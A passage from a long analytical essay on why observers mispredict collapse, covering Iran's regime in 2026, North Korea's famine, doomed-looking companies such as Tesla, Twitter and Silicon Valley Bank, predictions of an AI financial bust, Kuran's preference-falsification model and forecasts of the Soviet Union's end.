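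Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt that the Islamic Republic survived because people under attack rally round their leaders, which is a popular explanation for this record. It cites a study by TaeJun Seo and Yusaku Horiuchi of 46 conflicts between states, which used more than 34,000 survey answers from 27 countries and found that approval of the government fell on average.

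The scholars Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr argue that Iranians did rally, with anger at the United States pushing domestic quarrels aside and making a new uprising less likely. But their main evidence is conversations with Iranians, and Journal21 points out that they do not say how many people they spoke to or how they chose them.

In a June 2026 survey by the research group GAMAAN, 42% of respondents called the attacks military aggression against Iran, yet almost 60% said they were pleased that the Islamic Republic had been weakened. About 47% wanted a change of regime. GAMAAN recruits people online, so politically active people may be over-represented. Telephone surveys have the opposite problem, because people may hide their opinions from a stranger. The true level of support is uncertain, but the regime did not need a surge of public support to survive, because people under bombardment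 look for shelter and care for relatives, whatever they think of the government.

Sanctions have a slightly better record, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) rated 31% of 80 attempts to change a regime or promote democracy as at least partly successful. Many of the targeted governments also faced military or covert pressure. Pape reviewed the 40 successes listed in an earlier edition, which covered sanctions of all kinds, and attributed only five to sanctions alone.

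How well a regime withstands strain seems to depend partly on its type. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010), in *Dealing with Tyranny*, found that sanctions shortened the rule of dictators who governed through a personal following, but not of those backed by a party or an army. Personal rulers depended more on foreign income to pay their supporters. The other regimes, when sanctioned, raised more taxes and moved spending towards rewards and repression. An analyst who counts only the lost trade would miss this response.

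### Regimes born in revolution

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that some elites and armies hold together because of wars fought early in the regime's life. In their account, regimes founded in violent social revolutions last unusually long because their radical policies make enemies at home and abroad and so provoke wars. The new rulers either lose the resulting war or come out of it with a close-knit elite, a loyal army that they built themselves, and few surviving rivals.

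Iran fits this account well. After the 1979 revolution, the new rulers distrusted the shah's army, so they created the Revolutionary Guards. Iraq invaded the next year, and during the eight-year war the Guards became a large fighting force while the government destroyed rival parties. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026), the men in charge in 2026 came of age in that war and will fight back before giving in.

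Levitsky and Way include revolutionary regimes that lost their early wars. This reduces the risk of circular reasoning, since regimes that win such wars are bound to look stronger than those that lose them. Romanian troops ended Hungary's Soviet republic in 1919, Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979, and Afghan fighters with American air support overthrew the first Taliban government in 2001. All three regimes lost to forces on the ground. For Iran, this suggests that foreign attack can bring down a revolutionary regime, but that surviving an attack from the air alone would not show that the regime is safe from falling.

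The theory also gives a reason to expect trouble later, since cohesion from a shared war weakens as the people who fought it die or retire. Someone who was 20 when the Iran-Iraq War ended was about 58 in 2026, so in Iran this may take another decade or two.

### How North Korea survived its famine

North Korea in the 1990s is a harder test because one of the buffers almost disappeared. The state had fed most city dwellers through public rations, but then it lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser, and floods in 1995 destroyed crops. Rations shrank to almost nothing for many people, yet the government survived.

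The North Korean regime stayed in power through the food shortages partly by choosing who went hungry. Officials gave priority to Pyongyang, the party elite and the army, while the industrial north-east suffered some of the worst shortages. This was cruel but politically effective, because the hungriest people were unarmed and far from the capital. Many spent their days searching for food, and some who might otherwise have caused unrest escaped to China.

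Foreign aid covered part of what remained. *Famine in North Korea* (2007), by Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, describes how the government cut its commercial food imports as aid arrived. Aid meant for the hungry thus freed foreign currency for things the regime valued more. The government's economic controls weakened at the same time. Families began to feed themselves by trading in informal markets, and the poorly paid officials who were supposed to close those markets often made a living from bribes to leave them open.

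North Korea's police state stayed intact throughout. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), by Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, stresses that the state had left no independent organisations through which people could act together, and that it bought the loyalty of a small elite. The state also had several security agencies watch the army and one another. An army corps in the north-east reportedly planned a mutiny in 1995, but the government broke up the unit before any revolt spread. Senior officials had also seen what happened to their East German counterparts after unification, and could expect no better treatment from South Korea.

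North Korea's regime survived the loss of revenue because it could reduce the number of people it had to feed and the other buffers held. The case is an imperfect test of these explanations, since scholars developed some of them by studying North Korea. In Ethiopia, by contrast, Emperor Haile Selassie lost the army's support during the 1972–74 famine, which was less deadly than North Korea's by most estimates. Soldiers angry about their pay and conditions began to mutiny in January 1974, the movement spread through the army, and officers deposed him that September.

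### Measuring strain without capacity

The people who predicted the fall of North Korea, China and Iran measured the strain on each regime carefully, but they mistook it for a measure of the chance of collapse. That chance also depends on how much strain the regime can withstand.

Suppose an analyst is certain that a regime will face a severe crisis this year. In such a crisis, say, the security forces split one time in five, and when they split, someone manages to overthrow the regime half the time. The chance of collapse this year is then

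1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

An analyst can be completely right about a regime's crisis and still be wrong by a factor of ten when predicting collapse from it.

The error is easy to make because strain is much easier to see than capacity. Journalists can report prices, protests and deaths, but they can't see whether a colonel is loyal until someone orders him to shoot. Strain can also increase capacity, as the Iran-Iraq War did. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reports American assessments from September that Tehran thought it understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure better than before.

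Analysts can make the opposite mistake of treating a buffer as permanent because it has held so far. Ronald Burgess was right to call the Syrian regime cohesive in February 2012, but the same judgement in November 2024 would have been wrong within days.

### Survival without strength

In *Survival Is Not Strength*, Mina (2026) accepts that the Islamic Republic has outlived every prediction of its end, but argues that this is not a sign of health. A regime can keep its institutions running while it loses public trust and depends increasingly on force, and those institutions may then hide its weakness. Mina also wrote the Journal21 article, so both pieces give one person's view.

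The objection is sound. Suppose a government has reserves of $30 billion and spends $10 billion more each year than it takes in. It can pay its soldiers for three years but not in the fourth. Surviving those three years is no reason for confidence about the next, because the hazard rate is about to jump. But this calculation fails if the government finds new money, as North Korea's did.

Forecasters can also use the claim that a regime's buffers are running down to excuse failed predictions. No amount of survival could refute that claim unless they say what would look different if it were true. The Middle East Institute's *Intelligence questions as the war with Iran enters a more uncertain phase* suggests watching whether clerics and Guards stay aligned, whether chains of command stay intact, and whether the regime is still able and willing to repress protests. The table lists signs for the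 other buffers.

| Buffer | Sign that it is running down | Iran in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security forces | Units refuse orders or officers desert | Still able to act |
| Elite unity | Insiders defect or publicly back a rival system | No split that opened the way to a new government |
| Divided opposition | Strikes and protests in many cities follow one leadership | No national uprising |
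| Revenue | Soldiers and police are paid late or in money that is losing its value | Under threat from the blockade |
| Foreign support | Buyers of oil leave or demand much larger discounts | China and Russia opposed regime change but did not fight |
| Adaptation to sanctions | Smuggling routes close faster than new ones open | The blockade made sea routes harder to use |

A shrinking inner circle is an ambiguous sign. Al Nuaimi (2026), in *Iran’s next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime*, argues that the Guards are redefining who belongs to the inner circle and that the people they exclude could become the next opposition. With a smaller circle, the regime has fewer people to pay and those who remain may be more loyal, but there are also more former insiders with contacts and a grievance. Kim Jong Un's purges narrowed the North Korean elite after 2011 without causing a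 revolt. Al Nuaimi's view would gain support if excluded insiders began working together or found allies among officers who still command troops.

The Guards could also end the present regime without an uprising. If they bypassed the clerics and began choosing leaders themselves, both the ruling group and its rules would have changed, even if the country were still called the Islamic Republic. Forecasters who watch only for protests would miss this. *Why Iran's Fractured Regime Faces a Decisive Post-Khamenei Uprising* (Hakamian, 2026), published in July on the website of an exiled opposition group, predicted a revolt. No such revolt had occurred by the end of November.

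## Why do companies that look doomed survive?

Public companies disappear at about the same rate as dictatorships, roughly 7% a year, but usually because another company buys them. Bankruptcy is much rarer. A company that is losing money fast can often find someone willing to fund it for longer, so a forecaster who expects it to fail within months needs to know who might fund it and why they would refuse.

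### How often companies fail

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

About a quarter of the companies were still reporting sales when the data ended. Leaving them out makes companies look shorter-lived than they are, with a half-life (the time by which half of a group has disappeared) of seven years. When the researchers counted them as having survived at least until the data ended, the half-life rose to between 10.5 and 12 years, depending on the method. They settled on about a decade as typical, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 6.7% a year.

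That rate barely depended on a company's age, unlike a war's chance of ending. A company that had traded for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had traded for ten. But compared with what a constant rate would predict, fewer companies disappeared in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares, and more may reach a great age.

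Mergers and takeovers accounted for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. If these proportions held every year, about 0.5% of companies went bankrupt or into liquidation annually. The true failure rate was probably higher, because some of the companies that left the stock exchange (15% of the deaths) or died from other causes (28%) may have been in trouble. Counting all of them as failures would raise the rate to about 3.4%.

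Big companies seem to last longer. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that started out larger tended to last longer. *On the Mortality of Companies*, which also counts takeovers as deaths, found that 47 of the 100 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 index in 1984 were still in it in 2021.

Companies that commentators call doomed are more fragile than average, so these rates are too low for them. But even a company with ten times the highest rate would have about a two in three chance of surviving the year.

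### Tesla

In December 2016 the hedge fund manager Mark Spiegel set a target price of $0 for shares in Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company. According to Fortune (2016), Spiegel thought the Model 3, a cheaper car due the next year, might put Tesla on a path to bankruptcy even before the car's release.

In March 2018, John Thompson, who ran the investment firm Vilas Capital Management, said Tesla was "without any doubt" on the verge of bankruptcy and predicted a crash within three to six months (Donnelly, 2018, *Why This Chief Investment Officer Thinks Tesla ‘Is on the Verge’*). He estimated that Tesla would need about $8 billion over the next 18 months. *Tesla is Just Months From a Total Collapse, Says Hedge-Fund Manager* reports that he gave the company four months unless Musk pulled "a rabbit out of his hat".

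Thompson had good reason to worry, because Tesla was losing $2 billion a year. He explained in Fox Business' *Tesla collapse?* that the company covered its losses by raising money from investors, so a crash in its share price would cut off the funding it needed to survive. Musk later said Tesla had come within "single-digit weeks" of death while it struggled to build the Model 3, according to Axios' *Elon Musk says Tesla came "within single-digit weeks" of death* (2018). This is Musk's own account, but it suggests Thompson was right about the danger.

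The danger returned in early 2019, when deliveries fell by a record amount and Tesla's largest debt payment to date helped reduce its cash to $2.2 billion (Trudell, 2019). Tesla lost $700 million in the first quarter, so the cash would have covered about nine months of such losses. In May it raised another $2.7 billion, with $860 million from shares and $1.84 billion from convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares (City AM, *Tesla closes $2.7bn offering as it raises cash to fuel expansion plans*). By the end of the year Tesla was delivering cars at a record rate.

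A high share price helps protect a company from running out of cash. Tesla had a market value of $53 billion in March 2018, so it could have raised $860 million by selling new shares worth less than 2% of the company. Thompson thought the share price was absurd, but Tesla could sell shares to pay its bills as long as other investors accepted that price.

### Twitter

After Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, people predicted that its website would break and that the company would go bankrupt.

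Musk fired half of Twitter's 7,500 employees, and hundreds more then resigned. ZDNet published *Why Twitter will fail shortly*. In *Horrified Twitter onlookers see 2 scenarios* (Bajak, 2022), the security expert Robert Graham couldn't see "how the lights won't go out at any moment". Three engineers who had just left the company expected the service to develop problems but not to collapse soon, which proved the better forecast.

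DatacenterDynamics reported that another former employee gave a 50% chance of a major outage during the football World Cup that November and December, and a 90% chance of noticeable glitches. The site got through the opening match. A 50% forecast can't be far wrong on a single event, but it also gave users little information.

The financial danger looked worse. The purchase left Twitter with $13 billion of debt and payments of about $1 billion a year, while its cash flow the year before had been $632 million, according to *Elon Musk says Twitter bankruptcy is possible, but is that likely?* (MPR News, 2022). Musk told staff that bankruptcy was "not out of the question" (Fortune, 2022).

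Twitter's lenders had reason to wait. Morgan Stanley and six other banks had planned to sell the loans to investors at once, but at one point the market valued the debt at 60 cents on the dollar. Selling all of it at that price would have lost them $5.2 billion, so they held it for more than two years. In early 2025 they sold most of it for between 90 cents on the dollar and its full value, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley, Banks Shed Bulk of X Debt With $4.7 Billion Deal* (2025). Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that the last $1.2 billion sold for 98 cents on the dollar.

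By then the company, renamed X, had cut costs deeply. It earned $1.455 billion before interest, tax and depreciation in 2024, on revenue of $2.625 billion, according to 9fin. Investors also liked its stake in xAI, Musk's AI company, and Musk's closeness to President Trump. An analyst in November 2022 could not have counted on either, because xAI did not exist and Trump was out of office.

X now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and has shrunk. Its advertising revenue has fallen by hundreds of millions of dollars since the takeover, according to MediaPost's *SpaceX Q2 Earnings Show X's Shrunken Ad Biz* (2026). Twitter would have died in 2022 under the rule that Daepp and colleagues used, because it left the stock market and stopped reporting its sales that year. It has not collapsed by the definition used here, though many who predicted a slow decline can fairly say they were right.

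### Silicon Valley Bank and Evergrande

Silicon Valley Bank failed within two days of announcing that it needed money. The bank, which served technology start-ups, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise more than $2 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, the day regulators closed the bank.

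Tesla's request for money had calmed its investors, but the bank's request frightened its depositors, who could withdraw their money immediately. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100, and its bonds will pay $105 if held to maturity but would sell for only $85 today. If the depositors wait, the bank can pay everyone. If they all demand their money now, it can pay the first 85% of them in full and the rest get nothing. So a depositor should wait only if they expect the others to wait, and should otherwise try to withdraw before them. Soldiers ordered to shoot face a similar choice about whether to obey, and in both cases a small piece of news can change what everyone expects the others to do.

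Governments insure deposits to remove this reason to run. But the American scheme covered only $250,000 per customer, and more than 90% of the money in Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. On Sunday the US government promised to repay every depositor in full. This protected the bank's customers and helped calm depositors at other banks, but it didn't save the bank itself, and its shareholders lost their investment.

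The Chinese property developer Evergrande failed much more slowly. In June 2012 the American investor Andrew Left published a report calling it insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal later found the report misleading and barred Left from trading there for five years. Evergrande missed interest payments in September 2021, when it owed about $300 billion.

Evergrande kept going for those nine years because customers paid for flats before it built them and lenders expected property prices to keep rising. In 2020 the Chinese government limited how much indebted developers could borrow, which cut off much of the new money. Evergrande's default doesn't prove that Left was right in 2012, since most of the debts that brought the company down came later.

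After Evergrande defaulted, a Hong Kong court did not order its liquidation until January 2024. China's government slowed the company's failure but did not rescue it. Asia Times points out that the government directed the restructuring of developers' debts. Officials wanted Evergrande to finish the flats people had paid for, and a rush by creditors to seize its land would have prevented that.

The size of a company's losses is therefore a poor guide to when it will fail. An analyst also needs to know when the company's debts fall due and whether creditors gain by pulling their money out before others do. Twitter had years to repay its loans from seven banks, while Silicon Valley Bank's customers could empty their accounts by phone.

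### Right about the company, wrong about the date

Some investors who expect a company to fail sell its shares short. They borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. They pay the lender a fee for as long as they borrow the shares, so waiting costs them money even if the company eventually fails.

Suppose a short seller borrows one share and sells it for $100, and borrowing costs $10 a year. The company will certainly fail some day, and the share will then be worth nothing. Suppose also that the price stays at $100 until that day and the chance of failure is the same every year. Leaving interest aside, the average result depends on the hazard rate:

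| Chance of failure each year | Average wait | Average fees | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | $20 | $80 gain |
| 20% | 5 years | $50 | $50 gain |
| 10% | 10 years | $100 | $0 |
| 5% | 20 years | $200 | $100 loss |

In the last row, the short seller is certain to be right about the company's failure and still loses money on average.

The price may also rise before it falls. If the short seller has only $100 to cover losses and the share reaches $190 after a year, the $90 loss and the $10 fee use up the $100. The broker then closes the position, and the short seller gains nothing if the company fails a month later.

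The rise in Tesla's share price cost short sellers far more than the fee for borrowing shares. In January 2020, borrowing Tesla shares cost only 0.30% a year, according to Eva Fox of the Tesla blog Tesmanian. On the $12.79 billion of shares they had sold short, that came to about $38 million a year. They lost $2.8 billion in the first two weeks of that month because the price rose, according to Axios' *Tesla short sellers wish Elon Musk had funding secured at $420* (2020). Over the whole of 2020 they lost more than $38 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla short sellers lost US$38B in 2020 as stock surged*. An analyst quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla stock skeptics burn $18B with bad bets* said large losses were forcing some short sellers to close their positions as they hit their limits.

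Tesla's short sellers sometimes made money. They had lost $3.7 billion in 2017 by early May (Fortune (2017)), but made $890 million late that year when Tesla struggled to build the Model 3, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's sinking stock has made short sellers almost $1 billion*. They made another $1.2 billion in August 2018 (Morris (2018)). A short seller who timed the trades well could profit from Tesla's troubles even if the company never went bankrupt, so short sellers' profits and losses are only a rough measure of how accurate forecasts of failure were.

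A short seller can prepare for being early by keeping the bet small. Jim Chanos, a critic of Tesla, limited each short position to 5% of his fund, according to Institutional Investor's *How Jim Chanos Uses Cynicism Chutzpah and a Secret Twitter Account*. If Tesla's share price doubled, a fund with a position of that size would lose 5% of its value. By contrast, Tesla was the biggest bet in Thompson's fund.

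### Predictions of an AI bust

Since 2023, commentators have predicted that AI companies would run out of money or that share prices lifted by AI would crash. Either could happen without the other, and both could happen while AI keeps improving.

In August 2023, Analytics India Magazine warned that OpenAI might go bankrupt by the end of 2024. It cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $255 million a year. Microsoft had reportedly agreed a few months earlier to invest $10 billion, so the estimate did not justify predicting bankruptcy by then. In August 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the financial collapse of the generative AI bubble appeared imminent, probably before the end of that year. Instead, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October and announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025.

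In July 2024 the writer Ed Zitron argued that OpenAI could survive for more than two years only if it raised more money than any start-up in history and made a major technical breakthrough, among other things. OpenAI raised record sums and survived past the two years. Like Thompson with Tesla, Zitron saw how much the company depended on new money but underestimated how willing investors would be to provide it.

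In January 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby argued in the New York Times that OpenAI could run out of money within about 18 months, or by mid-2027. That deadline has not yet passed.

By late 2026 the industry had much more revenue, but it was also spending and borrowing more. SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, and spent $16.44 billion on equipment and buildings (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). Some of the growth came from buying the coding company Cursor and leasing out computers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also mentions reported deals with Anthropic and Google. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that such investment needs customers outside the technology sector. If AI companies are one another's main customers, trouble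 at one will reduce the revenue of the rest.

The Bank of England expected the largest cloud-computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank also said investors might doubt these commitments if they came to expect less revenue from AI. These warnings are about fragility and include no date or probability for a crash.

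The forecasts that set a deadline of 2024 failed. As with North Korea's survival, the lack of a bust so far is strong evidence only against the forecasts that gave the highest odds. If the chance of a bust had been 70% a year since August 2023, the chance of reaching December 2026 without one would have been about 2%, compared with 48% for a yearly chance of 20%.

People who think the forecasts were only early can point to the boom in internet shares. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares was at about 1,300. It passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in October 2002, lower than when Greenspan spoke. A short seller who acted on the speech would first have had to survive losses as prices nearly quadrupled.

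The growth in borrowing is a better argument, because it gives a reason to expect more danger now than in 2023. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment on a fixed date. As AI companies rely more on debt, a year of disappointing revenue becomes harder to survive, and their survival since 2023 becomes a poorer guide to their future. Still, bondholders can't all withdraw their money at once, as a bank's depositors can. The more likely danger is the one Tesla faced, that investors refuse to provide new money when a company needs it. Companies that depend on constant fundraising are more exposed to this than the largest cloud companies, which have profits from other businesses.

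Forecasters of an AI bust also need to say what would count as one. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, then partly recovered. Someone who had predicted that the bubble would burst in 2026, without saying how far prices would fall or for how long, could have claimed success that week. Even a lasting crash would not determine which companies fail. Amazon survived after its shares lost more than 90% of their value following the internet boom.

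## Why do real collapses take observers by surprise?

Almost nobody expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall in 1989, not even the people who brought them down. On 27 October that year the Czechoslovak police arrested Václav Havel, a playwright and dissident, who did not know whether he would be in jail for two days or two years. On 29 December parliament elected him president. Havel told this story to the US Congress in a speech reprinted in *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It). *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) reports that in early 1990 a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely.

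### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran argues that these revolutions came as a surprise because so many people had been hiding what they thought. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which is the side they take in front of others. Preference falsification means hiding one's real political views in public because stating them is risky. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Nathan, 2013) retells Havel's example of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in the shop window because everybody does and refusing could mean trouble. Passers-by take the slogan as a sign of loyalty, and the greengrocer reads the slogans in other shops the same way.

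In Kuran's model, people choose a side in public by considering how others will treat them and how uncomfortable it would be to pretend. Their treatment improves as their side grows, because a larger group offers more company and protection. Pretending is more uncomfortable for people who strongly dislike the side they pretend to support. The hope of a better government doesn't affect their choice, because one more supporter hardly changes the outcome and everyone will live under the new government whether or not they helped.

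Let S be the share of people whom someone expects to side with the opposition. Let x be that person's private preference, from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). The person joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for siding with the opposition, f is the reward for siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of society that must already be protesting before they will join. Thresholds are low for people who hate the government and high for its sincere supporters. This fits what happened in Iran, where some of the shah's supporters stayed on his side even after he had fallen.

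If Kuran is right, a revolution can surprise even well-informed people with a lot at stake. In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that the shah's position was very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the shah would suppress the uprising. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, did not expect his generation to see a revolution in Russia, but one began within weeks. Kuran chose these cases because they were surprises, so we can't use them to estimate how often revolutions surprise people.

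### One changed mind in a society of ten

*Now out of Never* illustrates the argument with an imaginary society of ten people. The table gives their thresholds at the start, after one person's threshold drops, and after the same drop in a slightly different society.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 1 |
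| After | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 9 |
| After, in the other society | 0% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 2 |

In a society of ten people, person 1 protests alone at first, because everyone else will join only once at least 20% of society is protesting. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and their threshold drops from 20% to 10%, so they join. With 20% now protesting, person 3 joins too, which makes 30% and brings in person 4. This continues until nine people are protesting and only person 10 still supports the government.

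In the other society, person 3 has a threshold of 30%, so the protest stops at two people. The average threshold there is 47%, the same as in the first row, where one person protests. In the second row, where nine people protest, it is 46%. Even a poll in which everyone told the truth would be unlikely to detect a difference of one percentage point.

Ornstein gives a more extreme example in *Tipping Points*, using a version of this game played with students. If every student will protest as soon as one other does, the class stays quiet however angry they are, until one student gets slightly angrier, enough to protest first, and everyone else joins in.

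An analyst who understood such a society completely would still not know when the revolution was coming. Suppose the analyst knows every threshold in the first row and knows that person 2 has a 2% chance each month of having that bad encounter. The correct forecast is then a 22% chance of revolution within a year and a 50% chance that it takes almost three years or longer.

Brichoux and Johnson (2002), in *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action*, object that citizens in Kuran's model can see how many people are protesting in the whole country, which real citizens under a dictatorship cannot. In their computer simulation, people see only their neighbours and are most likely to protest when they think their own participation could make the difference. In many runs little happened, but under some conditions, adding a few activists who protested whatever the others did led to large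 and lasting protests. This changes the explanation of how protests spread but does not make them easier to predict.

They also cite the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who thought that East Europeans had little left to learn about how unpopular their governments were. In 1989 people learned that those governments would give in. Some of the evidence for this was public. Poland's communists had allowed a partly free election in June and lost it, and the Soviet army did not intervene. An observer could therefore have raised their estimate of the odds of collapse in neighbouring countries without knowing anyone's private opinions.

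Kuran's example also leaves out the possibility that the last person might use force against the other nine. In Beijing, also in 1989, a few students knelt before the parliament building to ask for reform. When the government did not punish them, more people came, and protests spread to more than 300 other cities. Nathan describes this as the same kind of cascade. But in June the army fired on the crowds, and the regime survived.

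### Who foresaw the end of the Soviet Union?

Most Western specialists did not expect the Soviet Union to collapse. Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, report that in 1987 virtually all of them thought Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the communist system. Conservatives thought the police and the party were too strong to overthrow, and many on the left thought the system could improve. By the 1970s the conventional estimate, which the CIA shared, was that Soviet output was about 60% of American output. That estimate later proved far too high.

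William Odom, a senior US Army analyst of the Soviet Union, came close to foreseeing its collapse. He wrote that if Gorbachev wanted fundamental change, his chances of controlling it were "small, virtually nil". Odom concluded that Gorbachev must want something more limited. He was right about the danger but mistakenly assumed that Gorbachev saw it too.

Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in the West in 1970. He argued that the regime was becoming too rigid to deal with its problems, that living standards would stop rising, and that the non-Russian nationalities would then break away. He expected part of the elite to eventually decide that its future was safer without Moscow (Democracy Digest, *How great powers fall apart*). The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did roughly this in December 1991, when they declared that the Soviet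 Union no longer existed. But Amalrik also expected that a long war with China, starting by 1975 or 1980, would finally bring the regime down (Kirkus Reviews, 1970), and that war never happened.

Amalrik had little basis for the year he predicted. He first chose 1980 because it was a round number, and a friend persuaded him to change it to 1984, according to the encyclopedia article *Andrei Amalrik*. After he left the Soviet Union, he revised his forecast to say the country would last beyond 1984. He died in 1980, before the collapse showed that his original forecast had been close.

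The sociologist Randall Collins reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) reports that in about 1980 he predicted the Soviet Union would collapse within 30 to 50 years. Collins reasoned that it had expanded so far that it could no longer defend its long borders. He expected the central government to break down first and then lose the Baltic states, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Academic journals were reluctant to publish the prediction, and it appeared in a book of his essays in 1986.

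| Forecaster | Event | Cause | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalrik | Right | Right about nationalism and a rigid state, wrong about war with China | 1984, seven years too early |
| Collins | Right, including the loss of the republics | Overextension, which is plausible but disputed | 2010 to 2030, at least 19 years too late |
| Most specialists in 1987 | Wrong | Thought the party could keep reform under control | None, because they expected no collapse |

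Collins deserves more credit for predicting what would happen than for predicting when. At a risk of 7% a year, the rate that Geddes and colleagues' figures imply for the average dictatorship, 97% of regimes would fall within 50 years. Even at the 2% they found for monarchies, 64% would. Countries break up much less often than regimes fall, and Collins predicted a break-up when most of his colleagues did not. Still, one success is weak evidence for a theory. In a discussion among sociologists, Sanderson (1995) confirmed that Collins had made the prediction but suspected that luck had played a part.

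### Can anyone predict a revolution?

Kuran and Collins debated this question in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran argued that revolutions would keep surprising people because people would keep hiding their preferences. Collins replied that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, and gave his own forecast as the example. He favours a theory, explained in *Macrohistory* (Collins 1999), in which revolutions start at the top, when the state runs short of money. An analyst can count a state's soldiers and estimate its revenue without knowing what its citizens secretly think.

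Collins and Kuran disagree less than it seems, because Collins's forecast covered decades and Kuran was writing about the moment when people take to the streets. A state can be in long-term decline even if nobody can say in which month it will fall. But Collins's reply needs more than one case to support it. North Korea's government ran desperately short of money in the 1990s and survived, so financial strain alone is not enough to bring down a state. A fair test would apply his theory to many states in advance, including states that should be safe according to the theory.

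Kuran also argues that revolutions look inevitable only afterwards. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution had surprised the world and yet was the inevitable outcome of a long development. In Kuran's view, it seems inevitable because people speak freely about their grievances once the old regime has gone, and some who joined late claim to have opposed it all along. Historians therefore have much more evidence of discontent than anyone had beforehand, and some of it is false.

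Misremembering past forecasts adds to the problem. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When asked later to recall their answers, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

This objection weakens any list of Soviet failings drawn up after 1991, but it doesn't excuse the specialists entirely. Lipset and Bence rely partly on work from before the collapse. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet data to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. In a 1969 book on the country's future, six of the fourteen articles treated collapse as a serious possibility. Lipset and Bence say that specialists should have left the possibility of collapse open, but don't blame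 them for failing to predict what Gorbachev would do. That standard is reasonable, and meeting it would have required giving collapse only a modest probability.

Hidden discontent is also a poor reason to predict that a particular regime will fall soon, because if people hide their views, outsiders should be less sure of any forecast. In January 2013 Nathan described the strongest consensus since 1989 that China's regime was nearing its limits. He called regime changes "inevitable but not predictable", though he added that fundamental change in China still looked unlikely. Almost fourteen years later the Communist Party was still in power.

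### Syria from 2011 to 2024

The Arab uprisings began in December 2010, when Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police. Boyer (2025) models how such a local event can multiply the number of a regime's opponents once people's willingness to rebel has passed a critical level. Tunisia's president fled within a month, and Egypt's resigned in February 2011 after 18 days of protest. When protests spread to Syria in March, many people expected President Assad to lose power too.

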